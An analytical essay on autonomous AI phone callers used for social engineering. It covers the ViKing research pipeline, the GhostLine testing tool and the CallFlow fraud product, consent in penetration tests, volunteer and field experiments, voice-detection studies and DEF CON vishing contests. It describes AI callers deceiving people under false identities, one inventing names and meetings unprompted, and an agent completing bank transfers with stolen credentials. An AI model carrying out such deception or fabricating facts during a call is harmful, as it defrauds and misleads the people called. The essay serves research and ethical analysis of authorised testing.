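# Who should be allowed to run autonomous social-engineering agents against live phone systems

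## What an autonomous social-engineering caller is and whom a test affects

An autonomous social-engineering caller is software that phones people, holds a spoken conversation under a false identity, and tries to get information or access from them. No human chooses its words during the call. Security testers use such callers on organisations that have ordered a test, and criminals use the same components to defraud bank customers. Those components are sold openly, which raises the question of who may combine them.

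Social engineering is the broader term for tricking a person instead of breaking into a machine. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers acts ranging from tricking someone into revealing a password to gaining their trust to commit fraud. CPNI's *What is social engineering?* (2021), from the British government's centre for protective security, describes it as obtaining information "under false pretences" and gives the example of gaining access to IT systems through a "bogus pretext". A pretext is a false identity and the story that goes with it, such as a technician who needs to repair an account.

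Vishing, or voice phishing, means deceiving someone by phone into giving information, access or money. Attackers may make the calls themselves, hire a call centre or use robocalls, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Another entry in the catalogue, *Social Engineering*, lists AI-enabled voice as one channel for such attacks, and password resets and financial approvals among the attackers' aims.

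In a penetration test, a tester attacks an organisation's defences, with its permission, to find weaknesses. NIST's *penetration testing* collects seven definitions, including one in which evaluators mimic real attacks using the same tools as attackers. Several add that testers work under "specific constraints". None of the seven mentions permission, although it is the main difference between a test and the crime it copies. To test an organisation's staff, testers try typical scams on employees to see how many work, as TechTarget's *social engineering penetration testing* explains. Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, gives a standard example in which members of IBM's testing team phone a client's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password.

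### What counts as autonomous

A synthetic voice does not make a caller autonomous, because a person may still control what it says. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes P1, a subscription service on which scammers play messages pre-recorded in AI-generated voices. The scammer still decides which message to play next. Real-time voice impersonation, which the testing firm NCC Group has explored, changes how a human caller sounds, but the human still does the talking. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, a winning team's account of a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes a stricter standard, under which the software had to work "without any human intervention during the calls". Even then, a person picks the target, sets the pretext and starts the call, and may be able to listen in and hang up.

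Software that phones people and talks to them unaided, without deceiving them, is an ordinary business product. Deepgram's *Build an Outbound Telephony Agent*, sample code from a speech-recognition company, phones people who have asked for a home insurance quote, checks their details and books an appointment with a licensed agent. A rule against all software that makes calls unaided would also cover this agent. A social-engineering caller differs in using a pretext, which the operator supplies as text.

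### One turn of a conversation

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a caller, at the University of Lisbon for experiments with volunteers, and they describe how it works in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). Suppose the person it calls has just asked it a question.

1. Twilio, which rents out phone numbers and relays call audio to its customers' software, streams the sound of the question to ViKing.
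2. Google's speech-recognition service turns the sound into text and detects that the speaker has finished.
3. ViKing adds the text to a running transcript. It sends the transcript to a language model from OpenAI, together with standing instructions on the pretext and the goal.
4. The model generates a reply piece by piece. ViKing forwards each complete word to ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company, without waiting for the end of the reply.
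5. ElevenLabs returns speech, and Twilio plays it down the line.

ViKing then resumes transcribing, and the cycle repeats until one side ends the call. Forwarding single words matters because a long silence reveals that the caller is a machine. Turn-taking is also difficult because the software has to distinguish a finished sentence from a pause for breath. Makers of customer-service software are solving the same problem, and others can use their solutions. *Building an Inbound Voice Agent with Twilio and Deepgram* (Weathers, 2026) presents ready-made code that handles pauses and interruptions. Figueiredo and colleagues needed only about 1,000 lines of their own code to connect the services.

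Two other systems have nearly the same layout. GhostLine is a public tool for security testers. CallFlow is a fraud product that the security company Group-IB found alongside Balonx Sistema, a Mexican platform that rents phishing tools to criminals.

| Stage | ViKing (research) | GhostLine (testing) | CallFlow (fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone line | Twilio | Twilio | operators' own phone server |
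| Speech recognition | Google | Deepgram | OpenAI |
| Language model | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Synthetic voice | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs, with OpenAI in reserve |

Each company handles a different part of the call. The telephony provider knows which number phoned which. The speech-recognition company receives the call recipient's voice, and the voice company receives only the caller's half of the conversation. The language-model company receives the instructions and a transcript of both halves, so it has the clearest evidence that the caller is giving a false identity, but it may not know who is being called.

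This division of labour can vary. A voice-agent platform combines all the stages into one service, so one company can see the whole call. Operators can also run stages themselves. CallFlow's operators run their own phone server, though they still need a carrier to reach the public network. *Dialtone*, by the developer jaylfc, is an ordinary phone-agent project whose default installation runs the speech recognition, the language model and the voice on the user's own computer, while Twilio supplies the phone number. If a deceptive caller were built that way, no AI provider could notice it, and the telephony provider would be the only outside company involved.

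### GhostLine

*GhostLine*, an article on Starlog's review site for public software projects, describes a tool for making phone-based social engineering repeatable. The operator supplies a phone number and a plan for the conversation, and can have ElevenLabs clone a voice from a recorded sample. The plan divides the call into stages, from building rapport to asking for login details, with a branch for handling objections. The language model receives different instructions at each stage, so a tester can swap plans without rewriting the program.

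GhostLine also keeps records of its calls, with a cryptographic fingerprint of every transcript and audio fragment that would no longer match if someone later altered the file. But the database sits on the operator's own machine, so an operator could change a record and compute a new fingerprint to match. A second Starlog article therefore seems to go too far in calling the records legally defensible proof of what a call recipient disclosed. The log would help an honest tester reconstruct a call for a client, but settling a dispute about the tester's own conduct would require someone else to hold a copy of the fingerprints.

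The project's stated purpose is authorised testing only. Its introductory file, as quoted by Starlog, includes the line "No signed Rules of Engagement? No dialing." Rules of engagement are the written terms of a test, which set out whom the tester may contact, how and when, and when to stop. Starlog adds that, for this tool, they need to specifically permit vishing, voice recording and the capture of login details. The same file contains the claim that the cloned voice will do the social engineering "while you sip your coffee".

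Neither Starlog article describes the program checking for a signed document. If there is no such check, the condition is an instruction to the user, and a fraudster with the necessary accounts could ignore it. Starlog is a third party, though, and the developer may have changed the software since. Whether to publish such a tool is a separate question from whether to run it.

### The parties to a test

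The client orders and authorizes the test, and the tester carries it out. The call recipient is usually an employee of the client and usually does not know the call is a test.

A test can also affect people who never signed an agreement to it. If the caller uses a real colleague's name, that colleague has a stake in what the caller says, as does anyone whose voice the tester clones. Google Cloud reports that testers at Mandiant, its security firm, now use voice cloning against clients' defences. Some calls also reach the wrong people. Whalemate's *Vishing*, a page from a company that sells phone tests, asks each client for a call list that leaves out personal numbers, third parties and people on leave. Such numbers presumably cause trouble because a mobile number may have passed to a stranger, and a supplier's switchboard never belonged to the client.

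A test also involves the AI and telephony providers whose services carry out the deception, and regulators consider them involved too. In its *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, told the phone company RGTN USA that it was transmitting apparently illegal calls from abroad. Some callers had posed as a private business to obtain internal e-mails from employees. A permitted test could use much the same pretext, and a carrier that sees only the traffic would have trouble telling the two apart, because the difference lies in a contract between two other parties.

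### Permission and consent

According to SimeonOnSecurity's *CompTIA PenTest+ (PT0-003)*, a study guide for a testers' certificate, a client can authorise attacks only on its own operating systems, applications and data. A supplier whose service the client uses has to give separate written authorisation, and testers usually need the hosting provider's permission to test the layer it runs.

A company can agree to an attack on its accounts, but the receptionist who answers the phone has not agreed to it, and asking her first would spoil the test. In the ViKing experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting only people who had opted into studies involving deception. They had participants accept the terms beforehand, gave them made-up company data to guard and debriefed them afterwards. An employee in a company test guards real passwords and may have none of these protections.

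Testers can reasonably reply that staff answer calls on the employer's behalf, that the employer bears much of the loss when a caller fools them, and that criminals give no warning. Archibald and Renaud (2019) describe the point of such tests as letting an impartial investigator who means no harm find the weaknesses before an attacker does. This is a good argument that deceiving employees can be justified, but the employees still have not volunteered, so the justification has to come from limits on what the caller may say, what it may ask for, and what happens to the answers.

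Whether an employer can authorize a test depends largely on what the caller asks for. ViKing's callers tried to get one of three things: the chief executive's direct number, a secretary's work login, or the secretary's own social security number. An employer can plausibly put its own login at risk, but the social security number belongs to the secretary, and it is hard to see how the employer could permit a tester to extract it.

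The industry's own templates cover some of this. PTES, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, lists dealing with third parties and defining acceptable pretexts as separate matters to settle before a test begins. Whalemate wants someone at the client to approve the pretext before the first call, and promises that its caller will stick to the script. No one can promise quite that for an autonomous caller, because the language model composes each sentence during the call. The client therefore approves a pretext and a goal without knowing the words an employee will hear, and Starlog concedes that GhostLine may produce unexpected responses.

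### Why testers want automation, and why fraudsters do

A human caller handles one conversation at a time, gets tired, performs better on some days than on others, and finds it hard to take notes while staying in character. Starlog claims that most security assessments skip phone tests for such reasons, though it offers no figures. Software repeats a pretext the same way each time, which makes results from two departments easier to compare, and it transcribes every call.

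An autonomous caller also reaches more people than a human tester. Starlog contrasts a tester who phones 20 employees over two days with software that makes 200 calls overnight, and estimates the fees for a ten-minute call at 35 to 50 US cents, or $35 to $50 for a hundred. The site's rough figures leave out the tester's working time and any legal review, but the fees are low enough that a client could test all its staff instead of a sample. Starlog also expects a lag of two to four seconds before each reply, long enough to make an alert employee suspicious.

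All of these properties help a fraudster. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that vishing has tended to succeed more often than e-mail phishing but has been harder to scale, because each call required a person. That requirement has given the public some protection, and CallFlow is an attempt to remove it. According to Group-IB, the software supports 30 simultaneous calls by default, with a fictitious bank employee as the pretext and no human caller. Its control panel displays call volumes and success rates, much as a tester's report would. Group-IB also warns that a single operator could run hundreds of calls at once, though it projects this from the design and did not observe it.

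Criminals still use human callers, however. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes Work Panel, a console for criminal vishing crews that automates setting up fake websites but leaves the phone calls to people.

Scale does increase the harm an honest tester's mistake can do. A person who reaches a wrong number apologises and corrects the list. If software works through a faulty list overnight, dozens of strangers may get a deceptive call before anyone looks at the log.

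### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about these callers often run together who may operate one, who may supply one, and whom it may phone.

The operator is whoever chooses the target and starts the call. With GhostLine, that is the tester, but it can also be a vendor. GhostEye, a Y Combinator start-up, sells employers a service that automatically generates and launches scam calls to their staff, and the employer never operates the software.

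Supply covers a wider range of conduct. Twilio and OpenAI sell general-purpose components. Deepgram gives away sample code that it recommends as a starting point for any kind of outbound call. GhostLine's developer published a complete tool with the persuasion built in, and the owner of Balonx rents out a criminal one. Anyone can download a public tool like GhostLine, but Group-IB found that the owner of Balonx personally approves each new customer.

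Whom a caller may phone is a separate question from whether the operator is competent and the supplier careful. Volunteers in an experiment have agreed to some deception. Employees on their work lines have not, though their employer has. A supplier's staff or a stranger with a recycled number might be called without anyone's permission. DirectDefense reports that the organisers of the DEF CON contest assigned companies to the teams, whose software then phoned real people there. Whether those people were fair targets does not depend on the teams' skill.

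## Laboratory experiments with volunteers

The most detailed laboratory test of an autonomous caller used ViKing, the University of Lisbon system. In *Sounds Vishy* (2025), the revised version of their 2024 paper, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues report that ViKing got secrets out of 124 of 240 paid volunteers, or 52%. This early system ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the result is little evidence of the limits of current systems.

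### The ViKing experiment

Each participant played a secretary at a fictional company, Innovatech Solutions. A web page listed the company's public details, such as its opening hours, and its sensitive ones. ViKing then phoned the participant three times. Two of the calls were harmless, with ViKing posing, for example, as a courier who needed information for a delivery. In the third, ViKing posed as a partner company's chief executive to get the direct number of Innovatech's chief executive, as IT support to get the secretary's login, or as the personnel department to get the secretary's social security number. The researchers read the transcript of every malicious call and counted the call as a success if the transcript contained the secret.

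They ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people and strengthened the warning each time. They told the first wave only to act professionally, and the second that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers. The third wave also got examples of what to protect, including direct phone numbers, social security numbers and passwords. The fourth also watched a video in which they learned that phone-based attackers had already targeted the company.

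| Warning | Chief executive's number (of 20) | Social security number (of 20) | Login (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| General warning | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| Warning with examples | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| Examples and video | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

The general warning had almost no effect on disclosures of the chief executive's number, presumably because participants did not consider a phone number confidential. Once the instructions named direct numbers, these disclosures fell from 17 to 8. The last step, from 23 to 20, is too small to distinguish from chance. The waves ran one after another, so this was not strictly a randomised comparison, but timing alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 46 to 20.

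Of the 116 participants who kept the secret, 61 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for the request by e-mail. Putting the caller off is worth teaching because an employee can do it without realizing that the call is a fraud. Three participants gave false information, and technical faults ended the other four attempts.

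ViKing also made mistakes that would matter more in a live test. In one call it asked for the participant's own phone number instead of the chief executive's. With a real employee, it would have been collecting personal data that the client never agreed to put at risk. In another call, a participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name. It invented a name and a history of meetings, neither of which anyone had written or approved, and the participant hung up.

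The researchers also compared ViKing with a professional ethical hacker, whom they hired to seek the social security number from 20 new participants who had received the strongest warning. The hacker got it from ten, and ViKing had got it from eight of 20. Figueiredo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and suggest that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional. But with groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 40 percentage points to a ViKing lead of about 20, so they support only the weaker claim that ViKing was not hopeless by comparison.

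### What the volunteers had agreed to

The researchers' institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people, approved the project from design to publication. Before they could join the experiment, participants had to opt into deception in research generally on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They then agreed to the terms of this study, which covered its scope, the use of their data and their rights, but not that software would make the calls or what the calls were meant to obtain.

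The researchers revealed the deception in stages. After the calls, participants rated the caller without knowing that it was software. They learned this on the next page, then answered a second questionnaire about how realistic the caller had been. Finally, the researchers debriefed them on the study's goals. The researchers collected names and phone numbers, which they stored only in scrambled form, and paid participants £12 an hour for about 15 minutes' work.

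Participants could also withdraw, and 781 of the 1,099 who started did so without submitting anything, many perhaps because they had reserved several studies at once. An employee who picks up the phone during a company test does not have that option.

A developer or researcher can test whether a new model can sustain a pretext, or whether a warning helps, with volunteers and made-up data instead of access to live phone lines. Testing on unsuspecting employees needs a further reason, such as a client's wish to know how well its own staff and procedures resist such calls.

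### Why role-play limits the result

The made-up data protected the participants, but it also meant they risked nothing by reading out a social security number. Paid volunteers also want to complete the task. The researchers rejected 11 people who had not finished the calls or the forms, so hanging up on everyone might have seemed to put the fee at risk. One participant who gave out the chief executive's direct number in the experiment wrote afterwards that the IT company where they really worked never gave that number out.

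Other features probably made participants more careful than real employees. They had opted into studies involving deception, and they had read any warning minutes before the call, whereas an employee may have had security training months ago and be busy with something else. Nobody can tell from this experiment which effects are larger. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that their rates do not apply directly to the real world. The comparison between warnings is more useful because all participants played the same game, though the warnings' effect is probably exaggerated too, because participants had just read them.

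A much larger and newer experiment makes a different compromise by asking people how they would respond to a scam call instead of calling them. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of such a call. The voices came from six AI systems, including ones from OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs, and from human speakers for comparison. Of the participants, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for calls from a supposed relative in distress.

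In the newer study, people could imagine their own money at stake, which may be one reason the rate is so far below ViKing's. But a recording cannot respond when a listener hesitates, and people are poor judges of what they would do under pressure. The 16.5% also includes people who were only unsure. So the study is better evidence of how current voices compare with human ones than of how many people a live caller would deceive. Listeners rated the best AI voice, from the company Sesame, about as persuasive as the human speakers.

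### What a successful call costs

ViKing's malicious calls cost an average of $0.385 each in fees, whether or not they succeeded. Dividing this by the success rate gives the expected cost of one success:

- with the weakest warning, $0.385 ÷ 0.77 ≈ $0.50
- with the general warning, $0.385 ÷ 0.58 ≈ $0.66
- with examples, $0.385 ÷ 0.38 ≈ $1.00
- with examples and the video, $0.385 ÷ 0.33 ≈ $1.16

The conclusion of *Sounds Vishy* gives a cost range of $0.38 to $1.13, which does not match the paper's own calculation. Synthetic speech made up 72% of the cost. Warnings more than doubled the cost of a success and so make attacks less viable, as Figueiredo and colleagues point out, but an extra 66 cents will not deter anyone who expects to steal hundreds of dollars. The warnings helped mainly because fewer people gave the secret away.

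The calculation also leaves out most of a fraudster's work. The participants had supplied their own names and numbers and were waiting for the call. A fraudster has to build the software, find targets, call many people who never answer, replace blocked numbers and then turn the stolen information into money. A chief executive's phone number, for example, is worth nothing by itself. A tester avoids much of this work because the client supplies the call list and nobody exploits the answers. The estimate of $0.50 to $1.16 is therefore closer to a tester's running cost than to a criminal's, although it excludes the tester's wages.

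Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profits from vishing. They conclude that human callers lose money at US wages, while AI callers appear economically viable with several of the voice models. The profitable systems had an expected profit of only $1 to $3 an hour, against a loss of $27 an hour for a human caller. Using US wages also overstates the advantage of automation, since, as Figueiredo and colleagues note, criminal call centres often operate where labour is cheap. Automation probably lowers the cost of vishing, but neither study shows how much it would save the gangs that already do it.

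### From conversation to theft

ViKing stopped once it had the secret. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) studied the next step, in which software uses the stolen information while the victim is still on the line. They gave control of a web browser to GPT-4o, then a new OpenAI model that could converse by voice. A researcher played the victim and handed over passwords and security codes when asked. The team ran each of five scams five times and counted a success only if the real website showed the result, such as a completed transfer at Bank of America.

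| Scam | Successes (of 5) | Length of a successful call |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 112 seconds |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 77 seconds |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 122 seconds |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 | 183 seconds |
| Posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 | 86 seconds |

In total, nine of the 25 runs succeeded, or 36%. Since the victim always cooperated, this figure measures how often the software could carry out the actions, not how persuasive it was. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The bank transfer succeeded in one of five runs, which shows little more than that it was possible.

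For many of the scams, most failures came from misheard usernames or passwords. ViKing had a similar problem because it tended to interrupt people who were spelling something out. The bank transfer was hard because it took 26 actions on a complicated website, and the software had to retry several of them.

Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a successful scam at under $0.75, but they counted only the runs that worked. The successful bank transfer cost $2.51. If each of the four failed attempts cost the same, the cost per success was about $12.55, which is still small compared with what a thief could take from a bank account.

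Mishearing passwords and making mistakes in web forms are engineering faults, and Fang and colleagues expected later systems to have fewer of them, so their success rate is best read as a historical record from 2024. The experiment still matters for deciding what a permitted test may include. A caller that only asks for a login puts that login at risk, but one that also controls a browser can use it within seconds, before anyone at the client could step in. A client's consent to the first kind of test therefore does not cover the second.

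### Whether people can hear that a caller is a machine

After the reveal, the ViKing researchers asked participants when they had started to suspect that the caller might be an AI. Of the participants, 56% said immediately and another 26% said after a few exchanges. Figueiredo and colleagues report that 82% "recognized" an AI early on, but the question was about suspicion, and people who already know the truth can easily remember a vague unease as a correct guess. Before the reveal, half of the participants had rated the conversation as mostly or completely natural. The 82% is probably too high, though some of the suspicion must have been real, since many participants complained of slow replies and interruptions.

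Listening experiments avoid the problem of hindsight by asking people to judge each voice as they hear it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 clips from the start of scam calls to 22 listeners. Human speakers recorded half the clips, and a commercial voice service generated the rest from the same scripts. Listeners answered correctly only 37.5% of the time. The paper reports that this is reliably worse than random guessing, but also that the listeners' ability to tell the voices apart was close to zero. These findings are hard to reconcile, because someone with no such ability should be right half the time.

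The second statement rests on a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of AI clips that listeners labelled as AI, *F* is the share of human clips they labelled as AI, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If listeners label both kinds of clip as AI equally often, *d′* is zero.

The scoring mostly explains this result, because listeners could also answer "unsure" and the researchers counted that as wrong. Someone who guesses on three quarters of the clips and answers "unsure" on the rest will score 37.5% on average, with no ability and no tendency to choose the wrong answer. Bhatti and colleagues do not say how many answers were "unsure", but their results for each clip imply between about 12% and 21%. Guessers with that many "unsure" answers would have scored 40% to 44%. Among the definite answers, 42% to 47% were correct, which corresponds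 to a *d′* slightly below zero.

So the two results are roughly compatible, and the 50% benchmark was wrong. The experiment supports the claim that these listeners could not tell the voices apart, but it does not show that they did worse than guessing. Because it used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, it provides little evidence about voices in general.

A much larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), found that people have some ability to tell fake voices from real ones. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 voice systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, the kind that ViKing and GhostLine use. They recognized 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021.

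Müller and Choong's overall figures suggest that telling real speech from fake has become harder. The formula above gives a *d′* of about 1.2 for 2021 and 0.9 for 2026, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different voices. Müller and Choong instead interpret the results as growing distrust of real speech, with no decline in people's ability to hear the flaws in fakes. But if listeners had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, and they did not.

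Cloned voices can also mislead listeners about who is speaking. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time. An employee therefore can't rely on a colleague's voice as proof of identity.

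People recognize a machine more easily in conversation than in a short clip. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had 397 other people judge the recordings. The judges took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems' replies made sense, but their rhythm, stress and emotion did not sound right. The researchers had evened out the pauses beforehand, so slow replies cannot explain the result. A receptionist might be less likely to notice a machine, because the judges knew that some speakers were machines and were listening for them, while a receptionist is trying to deal with the call.

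All of these experiments predate the voice models released since the summer of 2026, and the newer ones may well be harder to detect.

### Whether it helps to know

ViKing's results give some reason to doubt that people will be more careful once they know a caller is an AI, as laws requiring AI callers to identify themselves assume (see the later section on these laws). Of the 240 participants, 197 said they had suspected an AI early on, and 124 gave up the secret. Even if all 43 participants who had not suspected an AI early on gave up the secret, the other 81 who did so must have been early suspecters. Taking the answers at face value, at least 41% of the early suspecters (81 of 197) gave up the secret anyway.

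Role-play weakens this inference considerably. Participants had no real secret to protect, and they may have assumed that an artificial voice was part of the study. Suspecting that a caller is a machine is also different from hearing the caller say so. But the same thing could plausibly happen at work, because companies use automated callers for ordinary business. An employee may believe that the caller is an AI and still believe its false claim to represent the personnel department, which is the claim that causes the harm.

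Experiments that tested disclosure directly suggest something similar, although none involved vishing. In an experiment with a persuasive chatbot, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people prominently that it was an AI made practically no difference to the shift in their views, which was 13.1 points. When people also learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and what its instructions were, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, a set of experiments with an investment game, people trusted an AI partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. The researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI reduced this effect.

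Disclosure can still affect whether people engage with a caller. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice bot offer work to 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. Response rates were about 11% lower when the bot said it was a bot. A duty to disclose that a caller is a bot would therefore lead some people to hang up, but it would probably do little for those who stay on the line. Disclosing the purpose of the call would protect them better, but testers can't do that without ending the test.

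A weaker rule would require the caller to admit to being an AI only if someone asks. That would leave the pretext intact for most of the call, but the rule works only if the model answers honestly. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports 42,000 voice tests of whether AI systems reveal what they are when asked, and disclosure rates varied substantially between models. A client that wanted this condition in its rules of engagement would have to test the specific AI caller, with its pretext loaded, before letting it phone anyone.

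## Calls to real people: field studies, contests and company tests

Figueiredo and colleagues used role-play because they considered it "ethically untenable" to extract sensitive data from real people. Other researchers, contest organisers and security companies have phoned people who did not know they were being tested. These calls were more realistic than ViKing's role-played calls, but many used simpler technology, and much of the reporting comes from companies that sell tests or training.

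### The Arizona State University study

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes the main academic precedent. In March 2017, the researchers used an autodialer to phone the work numbers of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University, none of whom expected the call. A recorded message claimed that the US tax authority (the IRS) was suing the recipient or owed them a refund, or that the university had awarded them a bonus or needed tax details before it could pay them. Anyone who pressed 1 was then asked for the last four digits of their social security number. The caller was not autonomous, because the message was fixed and could not answer questions or respond to doubts.

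The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to each of ten versions of the call:

| Pretext | Number and voice | Possibly tricked (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| University, pay | local number with a caller name, synthetic male | 31 |
| University, pay | local number, synthetic male | 21 |
| University, bonus | local number, synthetic male | 18 |
| IRS, lawsuit | toll-free number, synthetic male | 12 |
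| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number, synthetic female | 10 |
| IRS, lawsuit | local number, synthetic male | 6 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number, human, American accent | 6 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number, human, Indian accent | 3 or 4 (the paper's tables differ) |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number, synthetic male | 2 |
| IRS, refund | Washington number, synthetic male | 1 |

"Possibly tricked" is an estimate. 148 people entered at least one digit, and 37 people said in a survey straight afterwards that the scam had not convinced them. Subtracting those 37 leaves 111, or 3.7% of the 3,000. The system did not record which digits people pressed, so nobody knows how many people entered real ones, and a few said theirs were fake.

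The 3.7% is also a share of everyone the researchers phoned, and most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who listened and pressed 1, more than half then entered digits. So the 3.7% isn't comparable to ViKing's 52%, which came from people who were waiting for the call and spoke with software that could reply.

The comparison between pretexts is more useful. The two university pretexts without a caller name tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for the matching IRS pretexts. The university calls also came from a local number, but an IRS call from a local number tricked only 6 of 300, so the local number explains only part of the gap. Several people told the researchers they already knew the IRS does not make such calls.

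The paper's abstract instead names spoofed caller ID as the factor with a significant effect, but the researchers' test does not support this. The count was 21 without a caller name and 31 with one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.147). The researchers also did not spoof the caller ID, since the university's telephone office created a real directory entry for them.

Frightening messages tricked 23 of 600 people and messages offering a reward tricked 19, which is not a measurable difference. A client that forbids frightening pretexts in a test may therefore lose little realism, at least with recorded messages.

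### Ethics review and debriefing

The university's review board allowed the study to call people without their prior consent. Tu and colleagues argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the result, because people had to believe the call was a scam. To compensate, they called nobody twice, asked for only part of the number and kept none of it. They also gave the university's IT security group the call list and the caller numbers, so the help desk could reassure anyone who reported a call.

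These safeguards affected the measurement. Some people said they trusted the call because it asked for only four digits, while two found it suspicious because they expected a real payroll office to ask for all nine.

The university's personnel department strongly objected to the use of its name. The researchers then invented a "W-2 Administration", named after the US wage form, which sounded much like the real department. They apparently faced no objection to using the IRS's name, which appeared in seven of the ten versions.

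The journalism school noticed the calls after 2 hours and 45 minutes and later e-mailed a warning to its staff, without contacting the help desk that knew about the study. The telephone office began blocking calls because they were using up the university's incoming lines, although the autodialer was making at most about 30 at once. Complaints to the review board then stopped the study for roughly 12 hours, until the board decided that the benefits outweighed the harm. A company test on the scale of CallFlow, the fraud software, could likewise keep real callers from getting through.

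People who entered a digit immediately heard a debriefing, in which one of the researchers explained the study in his own voice. The other 2,852 heard no explanation, including anyone who hung up still worried about a lawsuit. The paper mentions no later message to them, though an e-mail at the end of the week could have reached everyone on the list.

A later study, *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), offers a compromise. Researchers recruited blind and sighted people for a study and took their phone numbers, supposedly to send appointment reminders. They then phoned these people unannounced with copies of real scam messages, some preceded by a spoken warning, and asked for consent afterwards. The researchers counted only whether people pressed 1. They refused to request any part of a social security number because they thought it too risky for blind participants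 who receive Social Security benefits. Unlike the Arizona State employees, these participants had at least volunteered for some kind of research.

Some earlier work was less careful. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) describes an experiment in which women phoned 50 employees and tried to get them to reveal the logins to their personal bank accounts. Sixteen (32%) gave a full login and another eight gave a username. According to Tu and colleagues, the employees already knew the callers, so the 32% measures trust in a colleague more than belief in a pretext. An employer also has no right to put an employee's personal bank account or social security number at risk.

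### The DEF CON contests: rules and consent

Each year at DEF CON, teams in a soundproof booth phone real companies in front of an audience. The Social Engineering Community, run by the security professionals JC and Stephanie Carruthers, assigns each team a company weeks or months ahead. Teams score points for learning details such as which antivirus software the company uses, what its badges look like and how staff lock up at night.

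Neither the companies nor their employees consent. The organisers told McKay (2024, *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*) that they do not inform the companies beforehand because doing so might affect the result. They also do not notify or debrief the companies afterwards, to protect the workers who answered from repercussions. Published accounts of the 2025 and 2026 contests mention no change in this policy.

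Protecting workers is a good reason to withhold their names from an employer, but a weaker reason to tell the employer nothing, since the organisers could describe the weakness without saying who revealed it. In DeleteMe's *Inside DEF CON’s Social Engineering Village*, a podcast episode from 2025, a spectator defends the contestants by saying "they're helping a company learn where they're vulnerable". But a company that never hears about the call learns nothing from it, so the benefit goes to the audience and to readers of the general reports that the organisers publish.

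McKay reports that contestants may not ask for passwords or personal identifying information, use pretexts that rely on fear, or pose as outside authorities such as the police. The journalist Stefan Wintermeyer watched the 2025 contest for the German magazine iX. In *Vishing: How to successfully attack even large companies by telephone*, he adds that the code of conduct bans calls to private mobile phones and forbids bots to use the voices of real chief executives.

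The Arizona State study would have broken several of these rules, since its calls threatened people with a lawsuit, claimed to come from a government agency and asked for part of a personal identifier. The contest therefore protects people better during the call. But the study had an independent board that could stop the calls, and it protected people better afterwards because it told at least some of them the truth.

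The contest also exposes the company. Wintermeyer describes a team that posed as a delivery firm and learned within two minutes that a site's surveillance cameras had been offline for three weeks. Loudspeakers carried the conversation to about 300 spectators. JC Carruthers told DeleteMe that the organisers do not check who comes in. They forbid recording (a later section covers the law), but a spectator could still remember that the cameras were off and use that to plan a burglary.

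One employee at Southwest Airlines answered several questions before he became suspicious, hung up and raised the alarm. The next day someone from the airline talked to the jury, and the employee later received a recording of the call, presumably made by the airline. He got the feedback a proper debriefing would have given him only because he had caught the caller.

Other contests set different conditions. Canada's HackFest (2024) allows calls only to the target company's employees and contract staff, and forbids posing as a government official or asking for personal information unrelated to the job. Temple University runs a student social-engineering contest with legal review, risk management and an ethics process, so a contest can evidently operate under outside oversight.

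### People against bots

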